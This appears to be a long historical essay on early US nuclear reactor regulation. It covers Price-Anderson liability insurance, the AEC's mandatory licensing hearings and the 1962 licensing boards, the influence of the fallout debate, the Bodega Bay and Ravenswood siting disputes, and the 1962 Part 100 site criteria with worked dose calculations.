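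In 1965 Congress arranged for the federal share of coverage to fall as private insurance grew. A 1966 amendment made companies give up certain legal defenses after the worst accidents, termed "extraordinary nuclear occurrences", so that victims could win compensation by showing that the accident had caused their injury, without having to prove fault. But the NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

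The 1975 amendments began to replace taxpayers' money with the industry's. *H.R. 8631* (Cannon, 1975), a White House file on the bill, reports that private insurers then offered $125 million per plant and the government covered the other $435 million. Under the amendments, if an accident exhausted the private insurance, reactor owners across the country would share the excess, at up to $5 million per reactor. At that rate, 87 reactors could replace the government's whole share, and additional reactors would raise the liability limit above $560 million. Congress also stopped counting legal costs against the limit.

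In 1988 Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor, which brought the total to about $7 billion. This matched the AEC's worst estimate from 1957, but prices had roughly quadrupled since then.

Large reactors now have two layers of cover. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures:

- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
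- After a larger accident, owners pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion in all.
- A possible 5 percent surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit on liability.

Congress extended the program in 2024, so new reactors can join it until December 31, 2065. Reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate.

The $7 billion accident projected in 1957 would cost about $80 billion in today's money, and the $16.3 billion available would cover about a fifth of that. Victims might also have to wait, because owners do not have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at one American site would be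 capped at $47.8 billion.

The current system gives every owner a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. But the shared payments fall due only after an accident, so an owner's everyday costs do not reflect the full risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for first-layer insurance at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.

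No American accident has reached the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The law therefore got money to people quickly after a frightening accident that released little radioactivity, but it has never been tested by claims larger than the available fund.

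The original limit still applies to reactors below 100 electric megawatts. One planned design groups up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Under current rules, one insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, and the federal government would pay any further claims up to a total of $560 million.

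## What did mandatory public hearings add?

The Price-Anderson Act also changed how the AEC licensed reactors. Senator Clinton Anderson had been pressing for changes since August 1956, when the AEC issued a permit for the PRDC reactor near Detroit after trying to keep its experts' doubts confidential. He had the Joint Committee's staff study whether to hold a public hearing on every reactor, whether to publish safety reports, and whether to move regulation into a separate agency.

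David Toll, the staff lawyer who did the study, asked to see the Safeguards Committee's reports on Dresden and on Consolidated Edison's reactor. The AEC refused at first. Mazuzan and Walker report that it relented after Anderson protested and the Safeguards Committee's members agreed to the release. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, opposed publication and mandatory hearings. He thought publication would make the reports less candid and hearings would waste time on formalities.

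In December 1956 the AEC tried to make a new law unnecessary by deciding to publish a notice and a staff analysis before it issued each permit, so that outsiders could ask for a hearing first. William Mitchell, its general counsel, argued that this would give the public nearly all the information a hearing would. But a workshop made up largely of industry lawyers had already recommended that every power reactor have a hearing while the industry was young.

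In the study, Toll leaned toward hearings and publication but found the arguments against a separate agency persuasive for the time being. Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 and then had the Joint Committee add it to the liability bill. Walker explains that the AEC disliked Anderson's changes but accepted them because it badly wanted the liability protection.

### What the 1957 law covered

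The law made the Safeguards Committee a permanent body of up to fifteen members, whom the AEC would appoint for four-year terms. It required the committee to review every license application for a commercial or demonstration power reactor, or for a testing reactor like the one at Waltz Mill. The AEC had to publish the committee's reports, apart from any secret material. It also had to hold a hearing on each of these applications after thirty days' notice, even if nobody had asked for one. The compulsory hearing did not apply to medical reactors or ordinary research reactors, and the committee reviewed those only if the AEC asked it to.

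The hearing requirement referred simply to an application for "a license". The AEC took this to mean one hearing before construction and another before operation. Its lawyers decided that later amendments needed hearings too, because otherwise an applicant could avoid a hearing on a difficult question by leaving it out of the first application and raising it later in an amendment.

Congressman Chet Holifield proposed that an adverse report from the Safeguards Committee should prevent the AEC from issuing a license, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The AEC could still license a reactor despite its experts' doubts, but it now had to make those doubts public.

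### A hearing with nobody opposed

In 1958 the AEC appointed Samuel Jensch, an experienced hearing examiner from the Federal Power Commission, to preside over its hearings. He had no training in reactor science or engineering. Once the AEC announced a hearing, its licensing staff could discuss the case with him only on the public record, so he could not privately ask its engineers to explain anything. His decision became final unless a party appealed or the commissioners chose to review it.

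Apart from the PRDC case, no member of the public contested a reactor application between September 1957 and the summer of 1962. The only parties at a typical hearing were the applicant and the AEC's staff, who had settled their differences beforehand and both wanted Jensch to approve the application.

One of these cases was a small reactor at Piqua, Ohio. The DOE Office of Legacy Management's *Long-Term Surveillance and Maintenance Plan* (2023) describes a 45.5-megawatt (thermal) plant that used an organic liquid to carry off heat and slow neutrons. The AEC built it as part of the demonstration program, and the city later ran it under contract. Local opposition was unlikely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Atomic City*, Piqua's officials had lobbied for the reactor, and the town named itself after it.

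The difficult part of the Piqua review came before the hearing. In August 1958, after an oral briefing from the AEC's staff, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards tentatively judged the site "not a suitable one", according to its *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958). That October it discussed the plan with the city and the builder, Atomics International. In May 1959 it considered a revised plan and said the site could be acceptable if the builder provided adequate containment with a reduced leak rate and designed the new type of reactor adequately. In July it concluded that the reactor could run there "without undue risk".

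In January 1960, Jensch issued a decision authorizing construction but not operation. The text published by the Atomic Energy Commission quotes the committee's conclusion and adds findings much like those for a private company's conditional permit.

The decision gives estimates of the radiation dose 750 feet away if the whole core melted. They were based on the assumption that all the volatile fission products, 38 percent of the total, escaped into the reactor building, but that only the building's normal leakage reached the open air. On that basis, even this "worst possible" accident would not produce injurious doses. The conclusion depended on the containment holding, which neither party had reason to challenge.

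The decision also describes the builder's qualifications. Atomics International had about 2,500 employees, and since 1957 it had run a 12-megawatt (thermal) experimental reactor with the same kind of coolant. The passage lists the Sodium Reactor Experiment among the company's achievements but does not mention the damage to that reactor's fuel about six months earlier. The Sodium Reactor Experiment used a different coolant from the proposed reactor, but part of Jensch's job was to judge the company's competence. An opponent's lawyer would almost certainly have asked about the accident.

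### Complaints about delay

The hearings were short. By February 1961, none had taken more than three days before the AEC issued a construction permit, and some had taken only one. The Yankee Atomic Electric Company, the first to go through hearings at both stages, spent a total of eight days in them.

The intervals between sessions caused more trouble. In 1960, after the Safeguards Committee approved Yankee's reactor for operation, the company proposed several minor design changes. AEC staff testified that the changes would not affect safety, but Jensch suspended the hearing until the committee reviewed them, which took 45 days. Critics thought such delays excessive, and one legal scholar said the AEC had a "bad case of dueprocessitis."

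Jensch could not judge the changes himself, and small alterations late in a project could matter, as the lining that PRDC added to Fermi 1 later showed. The delays resulted from giving the decision to someone who had to send technical questions back to the experts. These referrals also took up the Safeguards Committee's limited time.

Jensch did change the terms of one license, for General Electric's experimental boiling water reactor at Vallecitos, California. In 1960 he ruled that the company could not alter the reactor's design specifications, operating limits or procedures without the AEC's permission. General Electric appealed, arguing that this would slow its research. In November the commissioners let the company make changes within the limits set by its license if the changes raised no new safety question. Doubtful cases would go to the licensing staff, and only significant new hazards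 would require review by the Safeguards Committee and another hearing. The AEC later made this a general rule.

### Did the judge need to understand reactors?

Early in 1961 the AEC and the Joint Committee's staff each completed a study of the licensing process. They agreed that there were too many mandatory hearings but disagreed about who should preside over them.

Commissioner Loren Olson, the AEC's former general counsel, supervised the agency's study. He wanted to let the AEC skip the second hearing when a reactor raised no substantial new safety questions, and to stop requiring the Safeguards Committee to review every plant. But he wanted to keep hearing examiners. In his view, an examiner's job was to weigh the evidence others presented, which called for legal skill. Engineers on the AEC's staff and on the Safeguards Committee would already have checked the design.

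The Joint Committee's staff thought the most serious fault was the "lack of a technically qualified body to review the staff determinations". A fair procedure was not enough if the decision about a reactor was wrong. They proposed a full-time board of two technical experts and one specialist in procedure. The president would appoint its members, and the commissioners would have no power to review its licensing decisions.

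Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, went further in a third study and recommended a separate regulatory agency. Few of the industry leaders and law professors whom the Joint Committee consulted supported a separate agency, but most liked the idea of a board. The AEC had meanwhile removed its regulators from the supervision of the general manager, who also oversaw its promotional work. From March 1961, Price reported directly to the commissioners as director of regulation.

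The AEC had already weakened Olson's argument by giving its examiner a technical assistant. At the Joint Committee's hearings that June, committee staff director James Ramey asked Olson, "What if you gave him one more technical assistant and called it a Board?" Olson said the idea had a lot of merit, provided the board remained under the commissioners' authority.

That exchange became the basis of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-615* (1962). It let the AEC set up three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, with two technically qualified members and one "qualified in the conduct of administrative proceedings". The AEC would choose the members, and it kept the power to review their decisions. The law also cut back the compulsory hearings:

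| Application for a power or testing reactor | 1957 law, as the AEC applied it | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Hearing | Hearing |
| Operating license | Hearing | Thirty days' notice, with a hearing if an affected person asked for one |
| Amendment | Hearing, until the AEC began to exempt minor changes | The same as for an operating license, but the AEC could skip the notice if it found no significant hazard |

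The Safeguards Committee still had to review every construction permit and operating license for these reactors, but it reviewed amendments only when the AEC referred them.

The boards gained technical knowledge but much less independence than the Joint Committee's staff had wanted. The first panel had fifteen members: the AEC's three hearing examiners, the lawyer Arthur Murphy, and eleven technical experts. At least four of the experts worked at the AEC's own laboratories, and two were former members of the Safeguards Committee. The experts could understand the staff's calculations, but many came from the same small community as the people whose work they were checking. Congress later relaxed the requirement for two technical members. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2241*, those two members need only "technical or other qualifications" that the regulator considers appropriate.

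### Did the hearings change any decisions?

The Joint Committee had hoped that hearings would increase public confidence in the AEC, and that explaining a reactor in plain language might help engineers notice problems they had missed. Critics replied that the hearings were a show, held after the real decision had been made. Mazuzan and Walker largely support the critics. They call the uncontested hearing a pro forma proceeding and say that an applicant would not go to one with a safety question unresolved.

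Even if no application was refused, the hearings could have been useful, because applicants might have improved their plans to avoid public embarrassment. At Piqua, however, the Safeguards Committee had objected to the site long before the hearing, and the builder revised its plan in response to the review. If publicity encouraged better designs, the committee's published reports could have had much the same effect without a hearing. But these reports were usually short, bland and not very informative, because the committee had to find wording that up to fifteen experts could accept. The AEC's staff based its testimony on a more detailed safety analysis but kept that analysis out of the public record.

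The hearings should therefore be compared with the procedure of December 1956, under which the AEC already promised a public notice, a written analysis and a hearing on request. Mandatory hearings added the questioning of witnesses even when nobody had objected. This could in principle help people who lacked the money or knowledge to mount a case, but it depended on Jensch, who tried to defend the public without the expertise to find a flaw in the design.

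An examiner could be more useful when there was a real dispute about facts he understood. In 1958, a Los Angeles company that used radioactive material to inspect welds lost some of it, exposing several people to radiation. No reactor was involved, so the 1957 law did not require a hearing, but the AEC held one in September 1959 on whether the company's successor should get a license. Over two days, the examiner heard evidence on whether workers measured their exposure, roped off dangerous areas and kept proper records. The new company admitted that it had been working without a license, asked for advice on its records and promised to improve them. The examiner granted a license for a limited period, with special conditions on training and management. The AEC's staff had recommended the limited license, but the hearing let the examiner investigate a poor safety record and a company that was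 still changing its practices.

Even determined opponents seldom changed the outcome for a reactor. After the PRDC hearing, the AEC amended the construction permit but kept it in force, as Judge Edgerton (1960) noted on appeal. The boards were also limited in what they could consider. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (1971) on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made findings on the matters the AEC had listed in its notice of hearing.

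Opponents had more success outside the hearings. Walker writes that citizens' protests played a vital part in stopping two plants in 1963 and 1964, one at Ravenswood in the middle of New York City and one at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. The utilities gave up both projects before a licensing board could rule.

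## Did fear of radiation drive the safety reviews?

The protests at Ravenswood and Bodega Bay suggest that fear of radiation may have led the United States to review reactors so early. Americans first heard of atomic energy as a bomb, and in 1954 they learned that a bomb test could injure people 80 miles away. If that fear also made officials cautious about reactors, the early reviews owed more to the technology's frightening associations than to anything experts knew about power plants.

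Fear of radiation did not drive the first safety reviews. It did not come before them, and officials did not give it as a reason for them. Fear of fallout did, however, change other parts of the AEC's work.

### Which came first?

Mazuzan and Walker find that the public knew little about radiation from any source other than atomic weapons. As late as 1953, an American company was advertising a contraceptive jelly that contained radium, and many shoe stores X-rayed their customers' feet. People did fear atomic war, and both John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and a doctor's diary of the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini were best-sellers in the late 1940s.

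Specialists were more worried because they had seen the injuries radiation caused. In the 1920s, workers who painted watch dials with radium licked their brushes to a point, and some of them died. An American committee of experts recommended the first numerical limit on radiation in 1934. The health staff of the wartime bomb project adopted that limit and insisted on strict precautions, with the earlier injuries in mind. So the people who first ran reactors already had evidence that radiation could injure and kill, though none of it came from a reactor accident.

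The Castle Bravo nuclear test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954, alarmed the public. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, 80 to 90 miles away. The crew suffered burns, nausea and hair loss. One man died within six months, probably of hepatitis from a blood transfusion. Dangerous fallout covered an area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide.

By then the AEC had been sending its reactor designs to outside experts for seven years. Eisenhower had also asked Congress to let companies own reactors, in a message that Buck dates to February 17, twelve days before the test. Congress passed the law in August, when legislators could have had the *Lucky Dragon* in mind, but they argued mainly about private enterprise and public power and said very little about reactor hazards.

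The reviewers' standards are also hard to explain by fear of radiation. Edward Teller's distance rule would have allowed a neighbor to receive 300 roentgens in an accident, a possibly fatal dose, whereas the fallout debate was about far smaller doses spread over years.

The reviewers did not simply adopt the public's worries. In the late 1950s the public debate centered on strontium 90, which collects in bone. When the Safeguards Committee reviewed the Elk River plant in 1958, it concentrated on iodine, which did not become the main public worry until 1961.

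### How the AEC played fallout down

The AEC at first called the March 1954 explosion "routine". It prepared a public report on fallout, but objections from other officials, notably Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, delayed publication until February 1955. By then the physicist Ralph Lapp had used a speech by Commissioner Willard Libby and data from Japanese scientists to work out the fallout pattern, and had published it.

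AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, confident that the agency's position was sound, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent study. More than a hundred scientists took part. Their report of June 1956 agreed that fallout had so far added little to the radiation people received from X-rays and natural sources. But it concluded that "from the point of view of genetics," exposures to radiation "are all bad," because even small doses caused some mutations in reproductive cells and the damage accumulated.

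The Academy's report came out six days after the Safeguards Committee's letter on the PRDC reactor near Detroit, but the two groups were working on largely separate problems. The Academy thought a major accident "highly unlikely in a properly designed reactor" and was concerned about routine releases of radioactive gas. The committee wanted to know whether the core would melt.

Congressman Chet Holifield led the Joint Committee's hearings on fallout in the early summer of 1957. The witnesses agreed that no dose was too small to cause mutations, but they disagreed about whether there was a safe dose for other harm, such as cancer. If there was none, a tiny risk to each person could still mean many victims in a large population. The geneticist A. H. Sturtevant made this argument about genetic damage. He also objected when officials compared fallout with driving or swimming, because people could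 not choose whether to be exposed to fallout.

Lapp read the committee some of the AEC's past assurances. In 1955 one spokesman had said that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to cause harm. Another had said in 1957 that the tests did not have "the slightest possible effect" on humans. Holifield later wrote that the AEC's party line on fallout seemed to be "play it down".

Mazuzan and Walker are fairer to the AEC than Holifield was. The agency paid for important research and published much of the data its critics used, and most scientists agreed that fallout had not yet become a serious danger. But it consistently chose the most benign interpretation and sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Its officials could be blunter in private. In February 1961 Charles Dunham, who ran its biology and medicine division, told President Kennedy something no AEC spokesman had ever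 said in public, that if testing had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble."

The AEC was more candid about reactors than about fallout because the frightening estimates in WASH-740 helped its case for a liability law. Similar estimates for fallout might have turned the public against weapons tests, which the AEC thought essential to national defense.

### What fallout changed

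Fear of radiation most clearly affected the limits for everyday exposure. In the table, the figures for 1934 and 1948 are recommendations by the American committee of experts, and the later figures are AEC rules for its licensees. For X-rays and gamma rays, a rem equals a roentgen.

| Year | Workers, whole body | People living nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.1 roentgens a day, or about 30 a year | No limit |
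| 1948 | 0.3 roentgens a week, or about 15 a year | No general limit |
| 1957 | The same | One-tenth of the workers' limit, or about 1.5 a year |
| 1961 | 5 rems a year on average | 0.5 rems a year |

Experts made the 1948 cut before fallout was a public issue, because atomic energy programs were growing and many more people were working with radiation. The fallout debate did much to bring about the later cut. The American committee was responding to the Academy's report and to what Mazuzan and Walker call "public clamor". Its chairman, Lauriston Taylor, denied that the old limits had been dangerous. The new limits applied to normal plant operation and did not specify which accidents reviewers should plan for.

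The AEC also lost some of its authority because of fallout. In March 1959 Senator Clinton Anderson released secret letters about how long fallout stayed in the upper atmosphere. The AEC had said about seven years, but the Defense Department now thought two and Libby thought four. The difference mattered because fallout that came down sooner had less time to decay. Days later, an advisory committee to the surgeon general proposed giving the Public Health Service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety. The committee called it "unwise" to have one agency both promote and regulate atomic energy.

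At new hearings that May, most of the scientists thought that existing fallout was not a major hazard but that further testing could make it one. Eisenhower settled the dispute over authority in August by creating the Federal Radiation Council, a group of department heads and the AEC's chairman, to advise him on exposure standards. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare took over interpreting radiation data for the public.

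These changes hardly affected reactor licensing. The council's advice was not legally binding, and the council relied on the same outside experts as the AEC. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, told his staff that the president's decision would have "no effect on any activities presently being undertaken by AEC." Congress had made larger changes to licensing in 1957, but those resulted from the PRDC dispute. The fallout hearings took place while Congress was considering Anderson's bill and may have added to members' distrust of the AEC.

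### Did people fear power plants?

Polls show that concern about fallout grew quickly. In April 1955, only 17 percent of Americans could say what fallout from a hydrogen bomb was. In May 1957, 52 percent thought fallout was a "real danger" and 28 percent did not. But the worry rose and fell with the tests. In December 1961, after a large series of Soviet explosions, only 21 percent thought there was enough fallout in the air to be dangerous.

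There is less evidence about nuclear power itself. Walker describes the few early polls as "highly favorable", without giving percentages, and says that press coverage was overwhelmingly positive. A committee appointed by the New England governors called in 1955 for a nuclear plant "at the earliest opportunity", and Governor LeRoy Collins of Florida promised that nuclear energy could bring the South "economic emancipation". Governors would probably have been more careful if their voters had dreaded reactors.

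In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents rated nuclear power at or near the extreme for being involuntary, unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic and dreaded. The study helps explain why people might accept the risks of driving and reject those of a reactor. Sturtevant's complaint about involuntary risk shows that part of this reasoning already existed in 1957. But the survey dates from the 1970s, after years of public argument about reactors, so it cannot show how people felt about them in 1954.

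The historian Spencer Weart's *Nuclear Fear* (1988) is more useful on the earlier period. It traces images of deadly rays and atomic doomsday back to the early twentieth century, before anyone had discovered fission. Americans therefore probably already had frightening ideas about the atom when reactors arrived. They had hopeful ones too, and neither kind explains why a committee of engineers asked for a stronger containment.

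Fear of fallout probably did spread to reactors eventually. Walker notes that the first widespread objections to nuclear plants followed the fallout debate, though Mazuzan and Walker are cautious about how closely the public linked fallout with reactors. The disputes at Bodega Bay and Ravenswood give some idea of how much that fear affected licensing.

### Bodega Bay

In 1958 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company announced that it would build a power station on a headland at Bodega Bay, about 50 miles northwest of San Francisco. It had not yet decided whether the plant would be nuclear. Residents objected because they wanted to protect the scenery, the fishing and marine research. In 1961 the company confirmed that it would build a reactor that would generate 325 megawatts of electricity.

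After California's utilities commission dismissed their objections, the opponents had only the AEC left to persuade. The AEC did not consider scenery when it judged a site, so they put much more emphasis on safety. David Pesonen, who led their campaign, later said, "We didn't know much about radiation at the beginning. Our concern was scenery." A licensing file full of safety objections can therefore make people seem more frightened than they were.

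The opponents had found a real safety problem. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the reactor site was within a few hundred feet of the edge of the San Andreas fault zone, the source of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. The company's consultants expected one or two earthquakes of that size near the site within a century, but thought engineers could design the plant to survive the shaking if no active fault ran directly beneath it. In April 1963 Pierre Saint-Amand, a seismologist helping the opponents, inspected the excavation and saw what he called "a major fault zone" on one side of the hole. The company denied that the fault was active.

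Walker attributes the end of the project to AEC officials' doubts about its safety. The protesters helped raise those doubts by bringing in Saint-Amand, so they influenced the outcome more through geological arguments than through fear of radiation.

### Ravenswood

Radiation was a much bigger part of the dispute in New York. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens. Time's *Nuclear Energy Atoms Downtown* described it as a million-kilowatt reactor two miles from Rockefeller Center, and said nuclear plants made some people nervous by "reminding them of atom bombs". About 5 million people lived or worked within five miles of the site during the day.

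In February 1963, 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a public meeting in a Queens church. They applauded a biologist who told them that no dose of radiation was safe. The Academy had taken a similar view of genetic damage in 1956. In June the city council heard 59 witnesses on a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city. Most people who wrote to the AEC opposed a reactor in a large city, but few objected to nuclear power elsewhere.

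David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, was the opponents' best-known ally. He told the Joint Committee in April that he "would not dream of living in the Borough of Queens" with a large reactor there. He recalled that the agency had kept reactors isolated under his chairmanship, and he questioned whether safety equipment had improved enough to change that. The policy he defended dated from the late 1940s, well before the fallout debate.

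Meanwhile the AEC's staff was examining Consolidated Edison's proposed design, which had a concrete dome seven feet thick with two steel linings, and pumps to return any leakage to the inside. The staff's computer studies found that even if everything worked as planned, an accident could expose people to more radiation than the AEC's site criteria allowed. With so many people nearby, the staff wanted proof that practically nothing would escape. It called the difficulty of proving this "overwhelming", and a member of the Safeguards Committee called the site "lousy".

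The company withdrew its application in January 1964. It said it could buy hydroelectric power from Canada for 5 to 6 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.5 to 7 for power from Ravenswood. The Canadian price did not include new power lines into the city, and avoiding that expense had been the company's main argument for Ravenswood. In his longer book, Walker thinks the reviewers' doubts played a major part in the withdrawal, perhaps the decisive one. In his shorter history, he says the protests played a "vital role". Both may have mattered, and it isn't possible to separate their effects from the Ravenswood case alone.

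In 1965 Boston Edison proposed a 600-megawatt reactor nine miles from the center of Boston, with about a million people living within ten miles. The company held a series of public meetings and reported no opposition. Some people asked it to build the reactor in their town. In January 1966 the head of the AEC's reactor licensing division told the company that, in his opinion, the staff would not approve the site until engineers had more experience with the safety equipment. Boston Edison moved the project to a site near Plymouth.

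## When did case-by-case judgment give way to written rules?

Until 1962 the AEC judged each reactor and site separately, with no published standard that an applicant or a neighbor could consult. That year it issued criteria for sites. They were less than a year old when Consolidated Edison applied to build at Ravenswood, and they counted against that site. The AEC did not issue general rules for plant design until 1971, after utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors.

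### Why the AEC put off writing rules

Harold Price, the AEC's head of licensing, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that trying to write comprehensive standards would be fruitless. The government could not "spell out for each" type of reactor what protection it needed until that type had proved itself. The designs companies were proposing still differed too much for such rules.

Writing a standard could take years even when engineers knew the subject well, as it did for reactor pressure vessels. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers already had a forty-year-old boiler code when it set up a committee on reactor vessels in 1955, but according to Mazuzan and Walker, it did not add a section on them until 1963. The AEC had no such code to start from for reactor sites.

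Because the AEC reviewed each application separately, it was hard to tell whether it was treating applicants alike. In 1958, after the commissioners asked how Elk River compared with earlier decisions, a subcommittee of the Safeguards Committee met once and found the decisions generally consistent, though Willard Conner doubted that they would stay that way. A town that wanted a reactor could not ask for such a comparison, and had to propose a reactor to find out how the AEC would rule.

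The AEC had encouraged small towns to suggest sites for reactors, but its staff informally turned down Jamestown, New York. City officials complained that the staff was applying requirements that had not existed when the talks began in the summer of 1959. Oliver Townsend, who ran the state's atomic development office, asked the Joint Committee for hearings because other projects might waste effort in the same way.

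Companies wanted guidance too, but not firm numbers. In May 1959 the AEC published a draft rule that called for at least a quarter of a mile of controlled land around any power reactor, and half to three-quarters of a mile around a large one. Large reactors were also to be 10 to 20 miles from large cities. At an industry meeting that June, Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether Dresden counted as large. He said it did then, but would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison complained, by contrast, that fixed figures would hold back progress. The AEC withdrew the draft. In the *Notice of Proposed Guides* that accompanied its next attempt in 1961, the AEC attributed the opposition to arbitrary limits and a lack of experimental data.

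Both complaints were fair, since the draft didn't make clear which plants it covered and gave exact distances that nobody had derived. But the companies also had an interest in keeping the rules loose. They wanted to build near their customers, and a published distance would give opponents a standard to judge a plant against. A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, objected that the 1961 draft invited too many challenges from intervenors, the outside parties who contest a license.

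The Safeguards Committee also resisted. Its members feared that the public would take the numbers as certain, although no experiment could confirm them. They suggested that Clifford Beck, who had led the drafting, publish the numbers in technical journals instead. Beck answered that imperfect numbers would encourage research, because companies would try to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors were safer than the AEC assumed. After several rounds of revision, he and Price won the committee over by calling the document a guide instead of a rule.

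### Three distances from one accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved the site criteria in March 1962 as Part 100 of its regulations. An applicant had to assume a major accident in which the core largely melted, and calculate three distances. The definitions in the table below come from the AEC's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962), and the last two columns apply them to Dresden.

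| Distance | Test | Calculated for Dresden | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the exclusion area, which the owner controls | A person there for the first two hours receives no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Edge of the low population zone, whose residents the authorities could evacuate or shelter | A person there while the whole cloud passes receives no more than the same doses | 7.4 miles | Not listed |
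| Nearest town of more than about 25,000 people | At least one and a third times the distance to the edge of the low population zone | 9.9 miles | 14 miles |

Part 100 did not specify how much radioactive material the accident would release. The AEC put a sample calculation in a separate report, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), known to engineers as TID-14844. Beck had worked out its assumptions with the Safeguards Committee in 1960. In the assumed accident, all the xenon and krypton, half the iodine and 1 percent of the solid fission products would reach the containment, where half of that iodine would stick to surfaces. The containment would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day, and a light wind would carry the leak in one direction throughout.

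For Dresden, at 630 thermal megawatts, the calculation of the exclusion area runs as follows:

- The core holds about 15.8 million curies of iodine 131.
- A quarter of it, about 4 million curies, stays in the air of the containment.
- In two hours, one part in 12,000 of that leaks out, or about 330 curies.
- A person half a mile downwind inhales about 0.0001 curies, which gives the thyroid roughly 170 rem.
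- Other radioactive forms of iodine bring the dose to about 300 rem, so the exclusion area needs a radius of half a mile.

Under the distance rule of 1950, Dresden would have needed an exclusion area 7.9 miles in radius, or almost 200 square miles. The new criteria required less than one square mile. The low population zone extended nearly as far as the old exclusion area would have, but people could live in it.

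The new criteria set a much lower dose limit, 25 rem to the whole body where the old rule had allowed 300 roentgens. A reactor could meet this limit on less land than the old rule required because the criteria assumed a working containment. Even then, the calculation showed about 45,000 curies of iodine 131 leaking out before the rest decayed, more than twice what escaped at Windscale.

DiNunno and colleagues thought the real doses would probably be many times lower. For example, the wind would shift, and leakage would slow as the steam condensed, which alone might cut the dose by a factor of 5 to 10. They also listed ways the accident could be worse, and wrote that if the containment failed at the start, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude". The cautious assumptions gave a good margin for leaks from an intact containment, but very little if the containment failed.

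### Where the dose limits came from

The whole-body limit of 25 rem matched the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose that the radiation experts' committee would disregard in a worker's record. The thyroid limit of 300 rem had no such backing, and Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, told the Safeguards Committee in 1961 that no generally accepted figure existed. The AEC kept the limit at 300 rem, although J. A. Swartout of the Oak Ridge laboratory argued for 150 because the expert bodies set workers' thyroid limit at six times their whole-body limit.

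In this calculation, the dose is inversely proportional to the distance raised to the power of 1.5, so halving the permitted dose multiplies the required distance by about 1.6. With Swartout's figure, Dresden would have needed an exclusion area of 0.8 miles and a distance of nearly 16 miles to the nearest sizable town. Its actual distances were half a mile and 14 miles, so it would have failed both tests.

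The AEC called both limits "reference values" for comparing sites and said that neither was an acceptable dose for the public. It chose them, along with the other assumptions, to give distances close to those it had already approved. The match was loose, since five of the fifteen reactors in the sample fell short of at least one distance. Applicants could therefore learn from the criteria what the AEC had been doing, which was useful to a town like Jamestown, but the criteria were weak evidence that its earlier decisions had been safe.

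### Trading distance for equipment

Consolidated Edison's reactor at Indian Point was one of the five. It needed an exclusion area of 0.48 miles but had only 0.3. The AEC accepted the shortfall because the plant had a double containment. Part 100 formally allowed such exchanges, so the AEC could approve a site with unfavorable physical features if the design included "adequate compensating engineering safeguards". The industry had pressed for this emphasis on safeguards, and Mazuzan and Walker found that the AEC had copied whole sections of the final text from the Atomic Industrial Forum's redraft.

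The arithmetic gave companies a strong reason to add equipment, and they did try to beat the system, as Beck had predicted. A spray or filter that removed nine-tenths of the iodine from the containment's air would cut the low population zone's radius to less than a quarter. DiNunno and colleagues gave no credit for such systems in their example, but they estimated that washing and filtering the air could reduce the dose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

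Larger plants could hardly do without this credit. The sample calculation stopped at 1,500 thermal megawatts, for which it gave a low population zone of 13.3 miles. At 3,000 megawatts, the same method gives a zone of about 21 miles and allows no sizable town within 28 miles. Removing 90% of the iodine would reduce the zone to about 4.5 miles.

Part 100 still left much to the reviewers' judgment. It set no maximum population for the low population zone, and it specified only that very large cities might require "a greater distance". The AEC's refusal to allow reactors inside cities, probably its most important siting decision of the 1960s, was an informal policy absent from the criteria. Even an exact figure could be hard to apply. Under Part 100, no plant should be within a quarter of a mile of a known active earthquake fault, but at Bodega Bay the two sides disagreed about whether the fault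 in the excavation was active.

### Bigger reactors, and many more of them

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money on the deal and hoped to create a market. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. Walker puts the two companies' losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the orders came:

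| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17 percent |
| 1966 | 20 | 36 percent |
| 1967 | 31 | 49 percent |
| 1968 | 17 | 47 percent |

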